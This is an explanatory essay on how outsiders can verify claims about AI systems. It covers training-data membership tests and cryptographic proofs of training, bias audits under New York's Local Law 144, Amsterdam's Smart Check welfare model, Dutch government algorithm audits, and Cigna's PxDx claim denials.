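*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that a writer can rarely find comparable documents that the model was not trained on. To convince a judge, the writer must show that the model would probably behave differently if it had not been trained on their text. The direct test is to retrain the model without the text, which nobody outside the company can do. Later articles are a poor substitute because they differ in subject and style. Unpublished drafts differ from the final version, and publishing a text also changes what other people write.

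Zhang and colleagues illustrate the effect of publication with Harry Potter. Suppose J.K. Rowling had drawn her hero's name at random from a list on which "Leo Osborne" was just as likely. A model that had never trained on her books would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" in sentences from them, because reviews, fan sites and Wikipedia pages repeat the name. Comparing the two names would suggest that the model had trained on the books even if the company had removed every page of them from the training data.

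Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, described how a company could use this weakness in court. The company would run the auditor's test on similar texts it never trained on and show the judge how many the test wrongly flags as training data.

A publisher can create a sound comparison in advance by drawing a random string for each article from a large set and hiding it in the web page's code. If a model hasn't trained on the string, and the string has influenced nothing else on the web, its rank among all *N* possible strings is random, and the probability that it ranks in the top *k* is at most *k*/*N*. If the string ranks among the top 1,000 of a million, the risk of a false accusation is at most 0.1%. This verifies inclusion only for pages the publisher marked before the company copied them. A company that strips hidden code before training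 would also remove the string.

Zhang and colleagues also accept long verbatim passages as evidence. If a short prompt makes a model reproduce several distinctive sentences of a novel, coincidence is implausible. But *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers took the sequences a model had reproduced, removed them from its training data, and retrained it from scratch. The new model still completed 40% of them. Some had near-duplicates left in the data, and others followed simple patterns, such as counting. Reproducing a distinctive passage therefore shows that the model trained on those words, but they may have come from a review that quoted the novel. A review is an unlikely source if the model can reproduce a whole chapter.

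Third parties can also interfere with these tests. *What Really is a Member?* (2025) describes a scenario in which someone plants texts where an honest company will scrape them, which causes a membership test to give wrong answers about other texts.

### Showing that a model has not seen a text

A company accused of using a dataset can't clear itself with a negative membership test. Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations*, gave an existing test five datasets that a model had certainly trained on, and it detected only two. They propose a test called PRISM that looks for positive evidence of absence:

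1. The tester finds a reference model that is too old to have trained on the dataset.
2. The tester trains a copy of it on the dataset, and at the same time trains the copy to imitate the company's model.
3. The tester ranks the documents by how improbable each of the three models finds them.
4. If the company's ranking is significantly closer to the reference model's than to the copy's, the tester concludes that the company's model hasn't trained on the dataset.

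For all eight datasets in the main experiments, PRISM cleared the models that had not been trained on the data and did not clear the one that had. But the results depended heavily on the reference model. With small reference models of 70 or 160 million weights, PRISM wrongly cleared the trained model on three of four datasets, so a company that picks the reference model could influence the verdict. The test also assumes that a company used either the entire dataset or none of it, so it can't support a claim that a model was trained on no documents from a pirate library.

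### What discovery found

During discovery in an American lawsuit, each side can demand the other's documents and question its staff under oath. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a copyright suit that three authors brought in 2024, discovery revealed far more about the company's training data than it had published. Anthropic's model card for Claude 3 described the training data as a mix of publicly available information from the internet, non-public data from third parties, data from contractors and data Anthropic generated itself, but didn't mention books.

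According to Judge William Alsup's ruling of June 2025, one of Anthropic's founders downloaded Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books, in early 2021, and at least five million copies from the pirate site Library Genesis in June 2021. The company took at least two million more from another pirate library in 2022. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. Alsup held that training on the books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle.

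The model card's phrase "publicly available" may be literally true of files on a pirate site, so legal discovery showed how much the wording could cover without exactly refuting it. Internal records from 2021 are also better evidence than a summary written for a regulator, because Anthropic could not have tailored them to a lawsuit that began three years later.

Discovery gave stronger evidence of which books Anthropic had acquired than of which books each model was trained on. Anthropic trained on selected parts of its library, so a download record doesn't show which model, if any, used the book. Discovery is also slow and expensive, and courts often keep the documents confidential, so an author without a lawsuit sees only what a judge or the parties make public.

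### Proofs of training data

An auditor would depend less on old emails if developers recorded their training in a form that others could check. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, call such a scheme a proof of training data. Theirs has five steps:

1. The developer computes a digital fingerprint of every item in the dataset and combines them into one number. A public program turns this number into the model's starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single item changes both, so the developer can't easily invent a different dataset later that leads to the same model.
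2. The developer saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals during training.
3. The developer gives the auditor the data, the code and the checkpoints.
4. The auditor tests a sample of the data, about 1%, on the checkpoints. Models briefly overfit to whatever they have just trained on, so each part of the data should score best at the checkpoint that follows it.
5. The auditor looks for intervals in which the weights changed unusually far and repeats the training for those intervals. The result should closely match the developer's next checkpoint.

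The sampling tests took only 1.3% as much computation as the original training, not counting the repeated training. Choi and colleagues tried the scheme mainly on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights.

Step 4 can catch a developer that skipped data it claims to have used, but it can't catch undeclared data, since the auditor doesn't know what to look for. Step 5 can, because if the declared data reproduce the next checkpoint, little else can have been used in that interval. In one simulation, the researchers secretly added 5% more data, all computer code, to a single interval, and repeating that interval exposed the addition. But an auditor can repeat only a few intervals, and Choi and colleagues accept that a developer could hide modest additions in some of the others. They say the scheme can't yet detect copyright violations. A 100,000-word novel would fill only about a quarter of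 one of the 18,000 updates in their main experiment.

The auditor in this scheme sees all the data and weights, which few companies would allow. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZkAudit, a system that keeps both secret with commitments and zero-knowledge proofs, which ExpProof also uses for loan decisions. The developer first commits to its dataset and weights, and publishes a proof that training on the dataset produced the weights. An outsider then sends a question written as a program, such as whether any image in the dataset resembles one of the outsider's own. The developer runs the program on the secret data and publishes the answer with a proof that it ran the program correctly.

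ZkAudit comes close to verifying that data were not used, because the first proof rules out undeclared additions and the second covers every item in the dataset. The reliability of the answer depends on how well the program measures resemblance. If the developer started from a public model instead of random weights, the proofs don't cover what that model had already learned. A copyright audit cost $108, but it covered only a small image classifier trained on 1,020 pictures of flowers.

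### Reaching the size of current models

Such proofs are still far too slow for training large language models. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning, which changes only a small add-on to a model of 3 to 13 billion weights, takes two to four minutes. This is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. If the same ratio held for full training, a three-month run would take about 250 years to prove on the same hardware. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, are more optimistic about the future but acknowledge that enforcing rules based on training compute now "rests on self-reporting".

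*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reaches 13 billion weights by proving a weaker claim. The developer commits to the model's weights, the auditor then chooses some texts, and the developer proves how well the committed model predicts them. The researchers have timed the main operations but not a complete proof. An auditor could use this method to run a membership test on a secret model without trusting the developer's figures. The test's error rates would stay the same, because the proof doesn't cover what the model trained on.

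Replaying only parts of the training takes much less computation. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a program that runs alongside training, records a fingerprint of the data and weights at every update, and replays a random 1% of the updates to check them. On a model with 2 billion weights, it slowed training by at most 19%. If the developer discloses the data and the training procedure, an auditor can check whether a given text was in the training data. If the developer discloses only the weights and the test questions, the auditor can still check that the questions were not in the training data.

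The program runs on the developer's own machines, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't tamper with it. It also replays only a sample of the updates, so it can miss small falsifications. A developer that falsifies one update has about a 99% chance of going undetected, while one that falsifies 300 has a 5% chance. The method is therefore better suited to finding large-scale cheating than to finding a single book in the training data.

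Training records are weaker evidence without a replay of the training. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) proposes a training ledger that nobody can alter unnoticed, but acknowledges that an intact ledger doesn't prove that the training ran as recorded. *ReplayAudit* (2026) adds replay for companies that pay someone else to fine-tune a model, but the tested version can't yet prove that a particular item was in the dataset.

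Recording could also begin before training does. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes committing cryptographically to all the information that enters or leaves a data centre, in preparation for possible international agreements on AI. An auditor could then ask the developer to account for everything that came in. If the record were complete and did not include a particular book, no model in that data centre could have trained on the book after the recording began.

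## Fairness explanations: hiring audits in New York and a welfare model in Amsterdam

Organisations usually support a claim that a model is fair with statistics about its results. Even a complete record of the training data would not show how the model treats women and men, or people of different nationalities. New York City has made employers publish such statistics since July 2023, and Amsterdam spent years trying to make a welfare model meet a definition of fairness the city had chosen. In both places, outsiders later examined the figures.

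### What New York's law requires

Local Law 144 bars employers in New York City from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, calls the city the first jurisdiction in the world to require such audits of commercial systems.

Under the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the law covers tools that use machine learning or statistics to score, rank, classify or recommend candidates. It applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. An employer that gives the tool's score and an interview equal weight therefore falls outside the law. The auditor must not have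 helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either.

The audit consists mainly of two calculations. A group's *selection rate* is the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward. Its *impact ratio* is that rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 200 of 1,000 women and 300 of 1,000 men, the selection rates are 20% and 30%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.20/0.30, or about 0.67. The auditor calculates these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. The rule doesn't require them for age or disability.

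Some tools give each candidate a score and leave the cut-off to the employer. For these, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this measure can't reliably detect bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the distribution. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply and half of each group score above the median, but the 20 highest scores all belong to men. The impact ratio is 1.00, but an employer that interviews the top 20 will see only men.

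The employer must post a summary on its website that lists the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the rates and the ratios. It must also notify candidates at least ten business days before it uses the tool, but it doesn't have to offer them another way to apply. Cen and Alur point out that the rule doesn't specify whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole decision process around it.

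The law also sets no minimum ratio. Readers often compare the ratios with the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which American federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's as evidence of adverse impact. A ratio of 0.67 is well below that, but an employer that publishes it has complied with Local Law 144. By contrast, Illinois's human rights law has prohibited employers since January 2026 from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

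### How the ratio moves

An auditor can calculate very different ratios for the same tool without making an arithmetic error. In the table, only the data differ from the example above.

| Data in the audit | Women selected | Men selected | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One employer's applicants | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 0.67 |
| The same, plus 200 people of unknown sex who were all men the tool selected | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 500 of 1,200 (42%) | 0.48 |
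| The same, plus 200 people of unknown sex who were all women the tool selected | 400 of 1,200 (33%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 0.90 |
| The first employer's applicants, plus those of a second employer that selected 30% of 4,000 women and 30% of 4,000 men | 1,400 of 5,000 (28%) | 1,500 of 5,000 (30%) | 0.93 |

Many applicants don't state their sex or race. The auditor leaves them out of the calculation and reports how many there were, but doesn't have to report how many of them the tool selected. If the auditor reported that the tool had selected 50 of the 200 people of unknown sex, readers could work out that the ratio for women was between 0.52 and 0.91. Without that number, the ratio could be as low as 0.48, or the tool could favour women.

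Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. In 83% of them, the sex or race of some applicants was missing, and in several it was missing for far more applicants than it was known for. The researchers calculated how low each ratio could go if all the applicants with missing data belonged to the group in question. Among audits that disclosed the number of these applicants, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers accept that this assumption is unlikely to hold. When they instead assumed that these applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the rest, the figure fell to 28%.

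The last row of the table reflects pooling. The rule lets an auditor combine data from several employers that use the same tool, and an employer can rely on the result if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. A large employer's equal selection rates can hide a smaller employer's ratio of 0.67. Pooling can also produce a disparity that no employer has. Suppose one employer selects 10% of both women and men, and another selects 50% of both. If 900 women and 100 men apply to the first, and 100 women and 900 men to the second, the pooled rates are 14% for women and 46% for men, and the ratio is 0.30. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of an employer's own data its audit contained, and some employers had posted what appeared to be the same results.

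The result also depends on which groups the auditor compares. In the city's own sample audit, women have a ratio of 0.979 when the auditor compares only the sexes. When the auditor compares combinations of sex and race, Native American women have a ratio of 0.789, just under four-fifths. But there are only 17 of them among 2,571 applicants, and if the tool had selected eight instead of seven, their ratio would have been 0.90. The rule allows the auditor to leave out the ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as the summary includes the reason and the group's selection rate. Without those groups, the lowest ratio in the sample is 0.806, for Black men. An employer could then truthfully state that no reported ratio was below 0.8, even though the ratio for Native American women was.

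In practice, auditors also disagreed about which group to use for comparison. The rule divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate, so no ratio can exceed 1, but Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio above 1 in 54% of the audits. Those auditors had divided by a lower rate, which makes every other group look better.

When an employer has too little data from actual use, the auditor can use test data. Some auditors generated applicants' scores at random, so the resulting ratios contain no information about how the tool treats anyone, even if the arithmetic is correct. Only 16% of the audit reports relied on test data of any kind.

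Even as published, 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8, though never in a comparison by sex alone. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards, in some cases without demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

### Who publishes, and who checks

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool, and an outsider can't see how much weight a recruiter gives to a score. The researchers use "null compliance" to describe this situation, in which a missing audit shows neither compliance nor a violation.

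The audits that employers publish may be unrepresentative. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes why the researchers think employers post favourable audits and withhold unfavourable ones. A company's lawyers may consider it safer to violate Local Law 144 than to publish evidence that could be used in a discrimination lawsuit. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day, but only if it detects the violation.

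In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 had been ineffective. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The Comptroller's staff also called the city's 311 hotline to test how it handled complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

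The 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public postings, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, written by Timko and Schmidt for DCI Consulting, a firm that conducts these audits. They explain that the 32 companies came from lists of published audits compiled at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. The review therefore left out the much larger number of employers that had posted nothing. It also checked only whether companies followed the audit rules, which does not establish whether their tools are fair.

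The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised better handling of complaints, closer reviews of audits and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to research why so few people complain, to look for unreported violations, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller's staff had found.

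The city became more assertive in 2026 under a new commissioner, Sam Levine. In September Levine announced a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help the department build cases, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026). On 1 October the department and two other agencies issued a policy statement that a company is still responsible for breaking the law if it relied on an algorithm, as Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) reports. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees. These measures make the city better able to check audits, but they don't change what an audit has to measure.

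### Amsterdam opens its model

New York's audits show readers a page of ratios, whereas Amsterdam let outsiders examine the model itself. In January 2023 Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, asked the city for documents, code and data on Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. The city agreed at once. Rotterdam, by contrast, had told the journalists that it had never run code to test whether its own model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results of eight months of tests. MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw were partners in the investigation. Their joint story, carried by the Pulitzer Center, adds that the city disclosed several versions of the algorithm.

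Amsterdam's staff screen welfare applications and pass doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. The city wanted a model called Smart Check to take over the screening, reduce the number of investigations, raise the share that ended in rejection, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It chose an explainable boosting machine, which adds up separate contributions from its features so that people can see how it reaches a score. None of Smart Check's 15 features stated an applicant's gender or racial background, but its designers knew that some might act as proxies. A score above 0.56 sent the application to an investigator.

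The model learned from past investigations. More than half of the applications in the training data were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas the city normally flagged only about 7% of applicants. The labels were also caseworkers' judgements, which the city admitted were open to interpretation. If caseworkers had been harsher on foreigners, the model could have learned to be harsher too. Any fairness test that uses such labels has the same problem, because a "wrongly flagged" applicant is one whom the model flagged and a human investigator would not have.

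### One model, four measures

The city's figures for the original model show how much the verdict depends on the measure:

| Measure | What it counts | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of all applicants whom the model flags | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | Share of flagged applicants who did not need investigating | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | Share of all applicants whom the model wrongly flags | 13.7% | 17.7% |
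| False positive rate | Share of applicants with nothing to investigate whom the model flags | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by three of the four measures, but against Dutch applicants by the false discovery rate, since a flag on a Dutch person was more likely to be wrong.

Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share because an unjustified investigation harms the person investigated, and the city wanted to spread that burden evenly across groups. It rejected the false discovery rate as too narrowly focused on the model's efficiency.

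Anyone can work out from the table that equalising the false positive share would leave the false positive rates unequal. The false positive share equals the false positive rate multiplied by the share of applicants who have nothing to investigate, which was about 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for the others. If the city had lowered the false positive share for non-Dutch applicants to 13.7%, the Dutch figure, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch applicant. As long as the two groups differ in the share of applications that deserve investigation, no model that ever flags people wrongly can equalise both measures.

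The arithmetic rules out equality on every measure at once, but a poor model can sometimes improve on several together. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the trade-off when it says reducing bias on one measure is mathematically guaranteed to increase it on another.

### The correction and the pilot

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 30% more often than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. Overall, it was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were. The caseworkers had wrongly investigated women more often than men, but had wrongly investigated non-Dutch applicants, if anything, less often than Dutch ones.

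To correct this, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among the cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones, and among the rest it did the opposite. This weakened the association in the training data between features common among non-Western applicants and a need for investigation. After retraining, the false positive shares of the two groups were almost equal. But the gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially, as did the gap in the false positive rate between full-time parents and people without children. The city had tried to correct only biases by nationality.

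From June to August 2023 the city used the corrected model on all incoming applications, this time with real consequences. The bias changed direction, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also failed at its main task, because investigations increased while the chance that one would uncover a problem barely changed. In late November 2023 the city announced that it would shelve Smart Check.

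The journalists think the cut-off of 0.56 was too low, which is plausible because the model was trained on data in which more than half the cases were worth investigating. A low cut-off would explain the extra investigations, and a higher one could have reduced them. But it doesn't readily explain why the bias reversed, and nobody has established the cause. The city also couldn't tell whether caseworkers would have done better that summer, because the model had entirely replaced them.

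Official documents contain little of this. *Researchworthiness*, the entry for Smart Check in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, names the assessments the city carried out and lists the model as out of use. An auditor can use the entry to confirm that the city reports having done the assessments, but not that the model treated people fairly.

### From a statistic to a claim of fairness

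If an employer states, "our tool's impact ratio for women is 0.67 on last year's applications", an auditor can verify the claim by counting. Sometimes a reader can refute such a claim from the published figures alone. Gerchick and colleagues found published tables in which a group's selection rate did not equal the number selected divided by the number who applied.

But the auditor also has to ask where the dataset came from. In the city's sample audit, the vendor collects the applicant records and gives them to the auditor. The auditor can verify the ratio for those records but may have to trust the vendor that they are complete. To test this, an auditor could contact a sample of rejected applicants and check whether their applications appear in the data.

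Lighthouse Reports had the same difficulty in Amsterdam. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists designed the tests and the city ran them and returned the totals. The journalists acknowledge that the city could have sent them incorrect or even invented numbers. They saw no sign of this, and the city's unpublished internal reports largely corroborated the totals. The city also had no obvious reason to invent evidence against its own model, which makes the results more believable. However, the city couldn't reproduce its original division of the data into training and test sets, and some figures for the corrected model differed from those in the city's own bias report by more than rounding could explain.

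Only data from actual use can show whether a fairness statistic holds in use. Smart Check looked fair by the city's chosen measure until it was used on applications in summer 2023. An auditor who had checked the corrected model that spring could have confirmed the city's figures and still been wrong about how the model would perform in June. Fresh test data would have reduced this risk but not removed it, because applicants, caseworkers and cut-offs can change after the test.

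New York's rule partly allows for this by preferring data from actual use and requiring a new audit every year. But employers can set different cut-offs for the same tool, and an audit that pools their data doesn't show the effect of any one cut-off. Gerchick and colleagues also found that published audits often gave no version number, so a reader comparing the 2023 and 2024 audits couldn't tell whether the tool had changed.

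An auditor can't establish from data or by testing the model that the chosen measure is the right one. Amsterdam had a reason for preferring the false positive share, but someone who cares most about people with faultless applications could reasonably prefer the false positive rate. The auditor can check whether the organisation chose its measure before it saw the results, and can calculate the other measures so that the people affected can see how the choice disadvantages them. Anyone can calculate these measures from the totals that Amsterdam released, but nobody can calculate a false positive rate from the ratios that New York employers publish, because the audits don't record which applicants were suitable for the job.

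### Whether one person was treated fairly

A group statistic can't show a rejected candidate whether the tool treated her fairly. In the example with a ratio of 0.67, the tool rejected 800 women and would have had to select 100 more women for the selection rates to be equal. Even if unfair treatment explained the whole gap, the ratio wouldn't show which of the 800 should have gone forward.

A ratio of 1.00 wouldn't prove that a tool is fair either. Suppose a tool marks down applicants with a gap in their employment history, and 50 women lose their places as a result. It also marks up applicants with a qualification that more women have, and 50 other women gain places. The selection rates may be equal, but a woman who lost her place because of maternity leave has still been treated differently from a man who never took leave.

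An auditor examining her case has to work with her application. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes auditing each decision with counterfactuals that change what an application reveals about a protected characteristic. It recommends sending suspicious decisions to a person for review and treats the output as evidence rather than a verdict. If the auditor replaces the woman's first name with a man's and the same version of the tool gives the same score, the auditor has verified that her name made no difference to that score. This finding applies to her own case, but it doesn't cover the maternity leave. To test that, the auditor would have to decide what an equivalent man's history should look like.

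The test also requires the original application and the version of the tool that scored it. *Pramana* (2026), which promotes its own system for recording such evidence, argues that a candidate who wants to contest a decision needs to see the tool's claims about her and the basis for them. Local Law 144 doesn't require employers to publish any such information. According to the Washington Legal Foundation, Connecticut's lawmakers considered requiring employers to state the core reasons for an adverse decision but left this out of the law they passed, which takes effect in October 2027.

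Smart Check shows why a test of one person's case can't replace group statistics. Gender was not among its 15 features, so changing a woman's recorded gender would have left her score the same. The model would have passed this test for every woman in the pilot, although it wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men. To tell a woman whether the model had been unfair to her, an auditor would have had to find out which features raised her score, whether they were more common among women, and whether they were related to mistakes in applications. Because the model was readable, an auditor with her file could have calculated the answers to the first two questions. The third would have required evidence about past applications that didn't depend on the caseworkers' labels.

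## Responsibility explanations: who decided, and whether a human reviewed the case

When Smart Check flagged a welfare application in Amsterdam, a human investigator had to decide whether anything was wrong with it. Many organisations point to such a person when someone objects to an automated decision, and some have a legal reason to. New York's hiring law, for example, doesn't cover an employer that gives a tool's score no more weight than an interview. An auditor therefore needs to find out whether the person considered the case or only approved the software's output.

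### What the organisation claims

The ICO expects a responsibility explanation to identify who is accountable at each stage, from defining the system's purpose to explaining its results. This includes any outside company that supplied part of the system. The explanation should also cover how to request a human review, how long the review will take and what the reviewer will consider. If a person was meaningfully involved in the original decision, the organisation has to explain how and why that person reached it.

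An auditor can check the roles against contracts, job descriptions and minutes, and can ask the people in those roles how they understand their duties. The auditor can test the route to human review by using it, much as the New York State Comptroller's staff tested the city's hotline. Applicants who were refused loans could request a review on the auditor's behalf, and some could enclose a new payslip that should change the result. If the replies address the payslip, the auditor has verified that the route worked for those applicants.

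Access to the model doesn't show whether a loan officer considered an application before the lender refused it. To check that, the auditor needs logs of what the officer opened and for how long, and interviews with officers about how they work. The Netherlands Court of Audit argues in its full Dutch report, *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), that decisions by algorithm are in principle more transparent than human ones, because the algorithm's instructions are written down.

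### Nine Dutch government algorithms

The Dutch government had no set of basic requirements for its algorithms, so the Netherlands Court of Audit wrote one and published it with *Understanding algorithms* (2021). The framework covers governance and accountability, model and data, privacy, IT controls and ethics. Each part lists risks and questions, and the auditors score the answers. *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government* explains that the framework applies to simple rule-based systems as well as machine learning.

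In 2022 the auditors applied it to nine algorithms. They chose algorithms that had large effects on people or businesses and that they thought agencies were most likely to be misusing, so the results don't represent the government as a whole. The table combines the descriptions in the Dutch report with the findings in the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022).

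| Organisation | What the algorithm helps to do | Decides some cases alone? | Main shortcomings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver testing office | Judge medical fitness to drive | Yes | None |
| Judicial collection agency | Match traffic fines to number plates | No | None |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Alert councils to welfare payments that need checking | No | None |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Assess businesses' claims for pandemic support | Yes | IT controls |
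| Tax authority's benefits department | Award housing benefit | Yes | IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Assess state pension claims | Yes | IT controls |
| Migration directorate | Find out whether a foreigner is already registered | No | Several, including no agreement with its supplier on responsibilities |
| National Office for Identity Data | Judge the quality of passport photos | No | Several, including no agreement with its supplier on responsibilities |
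| Police | Predict where and when incidents are likely | No | Several, including no check for bias |

Two of the nine organisations could not have given a truthful responsibility explanation. The migration directorate and the identity data office had outsourced the development and management of their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what. The identity data office also could not verify for itself that its algorithm judged passport photos correctly. An auditor can establish gaps like these from contracts and interviews, without testing the algorithm.

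Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The auditors treated this as a security risk, but it also weakens any claim about who decided. If an agency doesn't know who could log in, an entry under an official's name is poor evidence that the official made the decision.

For one algorithm, the auditors also studied what officials did, by interviewing staff at the Netherlands Enterprise Agency and the economics ministry and analysing documents about the process. The agency's software compared each business's application for pandemic support with other government data, such as tax returns. If it rated the application low-risk, it approved the payment without involving an official, and the business received the money within five days. An official examined the high-risk applications, could ask for more information, and then approved or refused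 them.

These documents would refute a claim that an official reviewed every application. They support the narrower claim that an official decided the high-risk ones, but only the records of individual cases could show how carefully the official decided them.

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) recommends that ministers put agreements with suppliers in writing and continuously monitor whether both sides keep them. The minister responsible for digitisation promised to work with the audited organisations on the shortcomings. The auditors found the responses of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying" because they seemed to conflict with that promise.

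In a wider audit in October 2024, auditors counted 433 AI systems in central government, according to DutchNews.nl (2024). Agencies had not properly assessed the risks of about half of them. Only 5% appeared in the public Algorithm Register, so outsiders have no register entry to start from for the rest. Agencies rated 30 systems as high-risk, but the Algemene Rekenkamer warns that agencies have an incentive to avoid that rating because it brings the AI Act's strict requirements.

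### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The American health insurer Cigna told the public that doctors reviewed its denials, and journalists obtained internal records that let them check this. The denials came from PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", a system that compares the billing code for a test or treatment with the code for the patient's condition. If Cigna's coverage policy lists the condition as a reason for the test or treatment, the software approves payment. Otherwise, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, who can sign the denial. Cigna says on its website that it uses PxDx for about 50 low-cost procedures, that the software automatically pays 94% of the claims, and that medical directors review those where the codes don't match.

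In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims through its PxDx system in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months. Former Cigna doctors said they signed denials in batches without seeing patient records. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one of them said. Alan Muney, the doctor whose team built the system, said no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

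The director with 121,000 denials had signed a letter telling Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, that his $350 vitamin D test was not medically necessary. The test had found a deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. He then went to an independent reviewer, who found the test justified, and Cigna paid. Human review was therefore available and eventually worked for him, but this does not show whether anyone considered his claim before the first denial.

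Cigna compiled the figures to track its own doctors. The journalists had to rely on former Cigna doctors to confirm that the numbers in the "PxDx" column were denials, and Cigna didn't answer detailed questions about the figures.

Cigna told the journalists that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides set out their case, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but offers no other. It says medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approved a denial, but it doesn't mention patient records. The two accounts therefore differ less than they seem to, and much of the dispute is about whether looking at the codes and the policy counts as a review. Cigna (2023) also stresses that PxDx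 runs after treatment, so it denies payment rather than care, and that patients who use doctors in Cigna's network should not receive a bill.

### The lawsuit

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors operated the system. Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument in March 2025. The *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) holds that Cigna could not reasonably read the promise as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". Drozd did not decide whether Cigna's doctors had only pushed a button, because a judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true.

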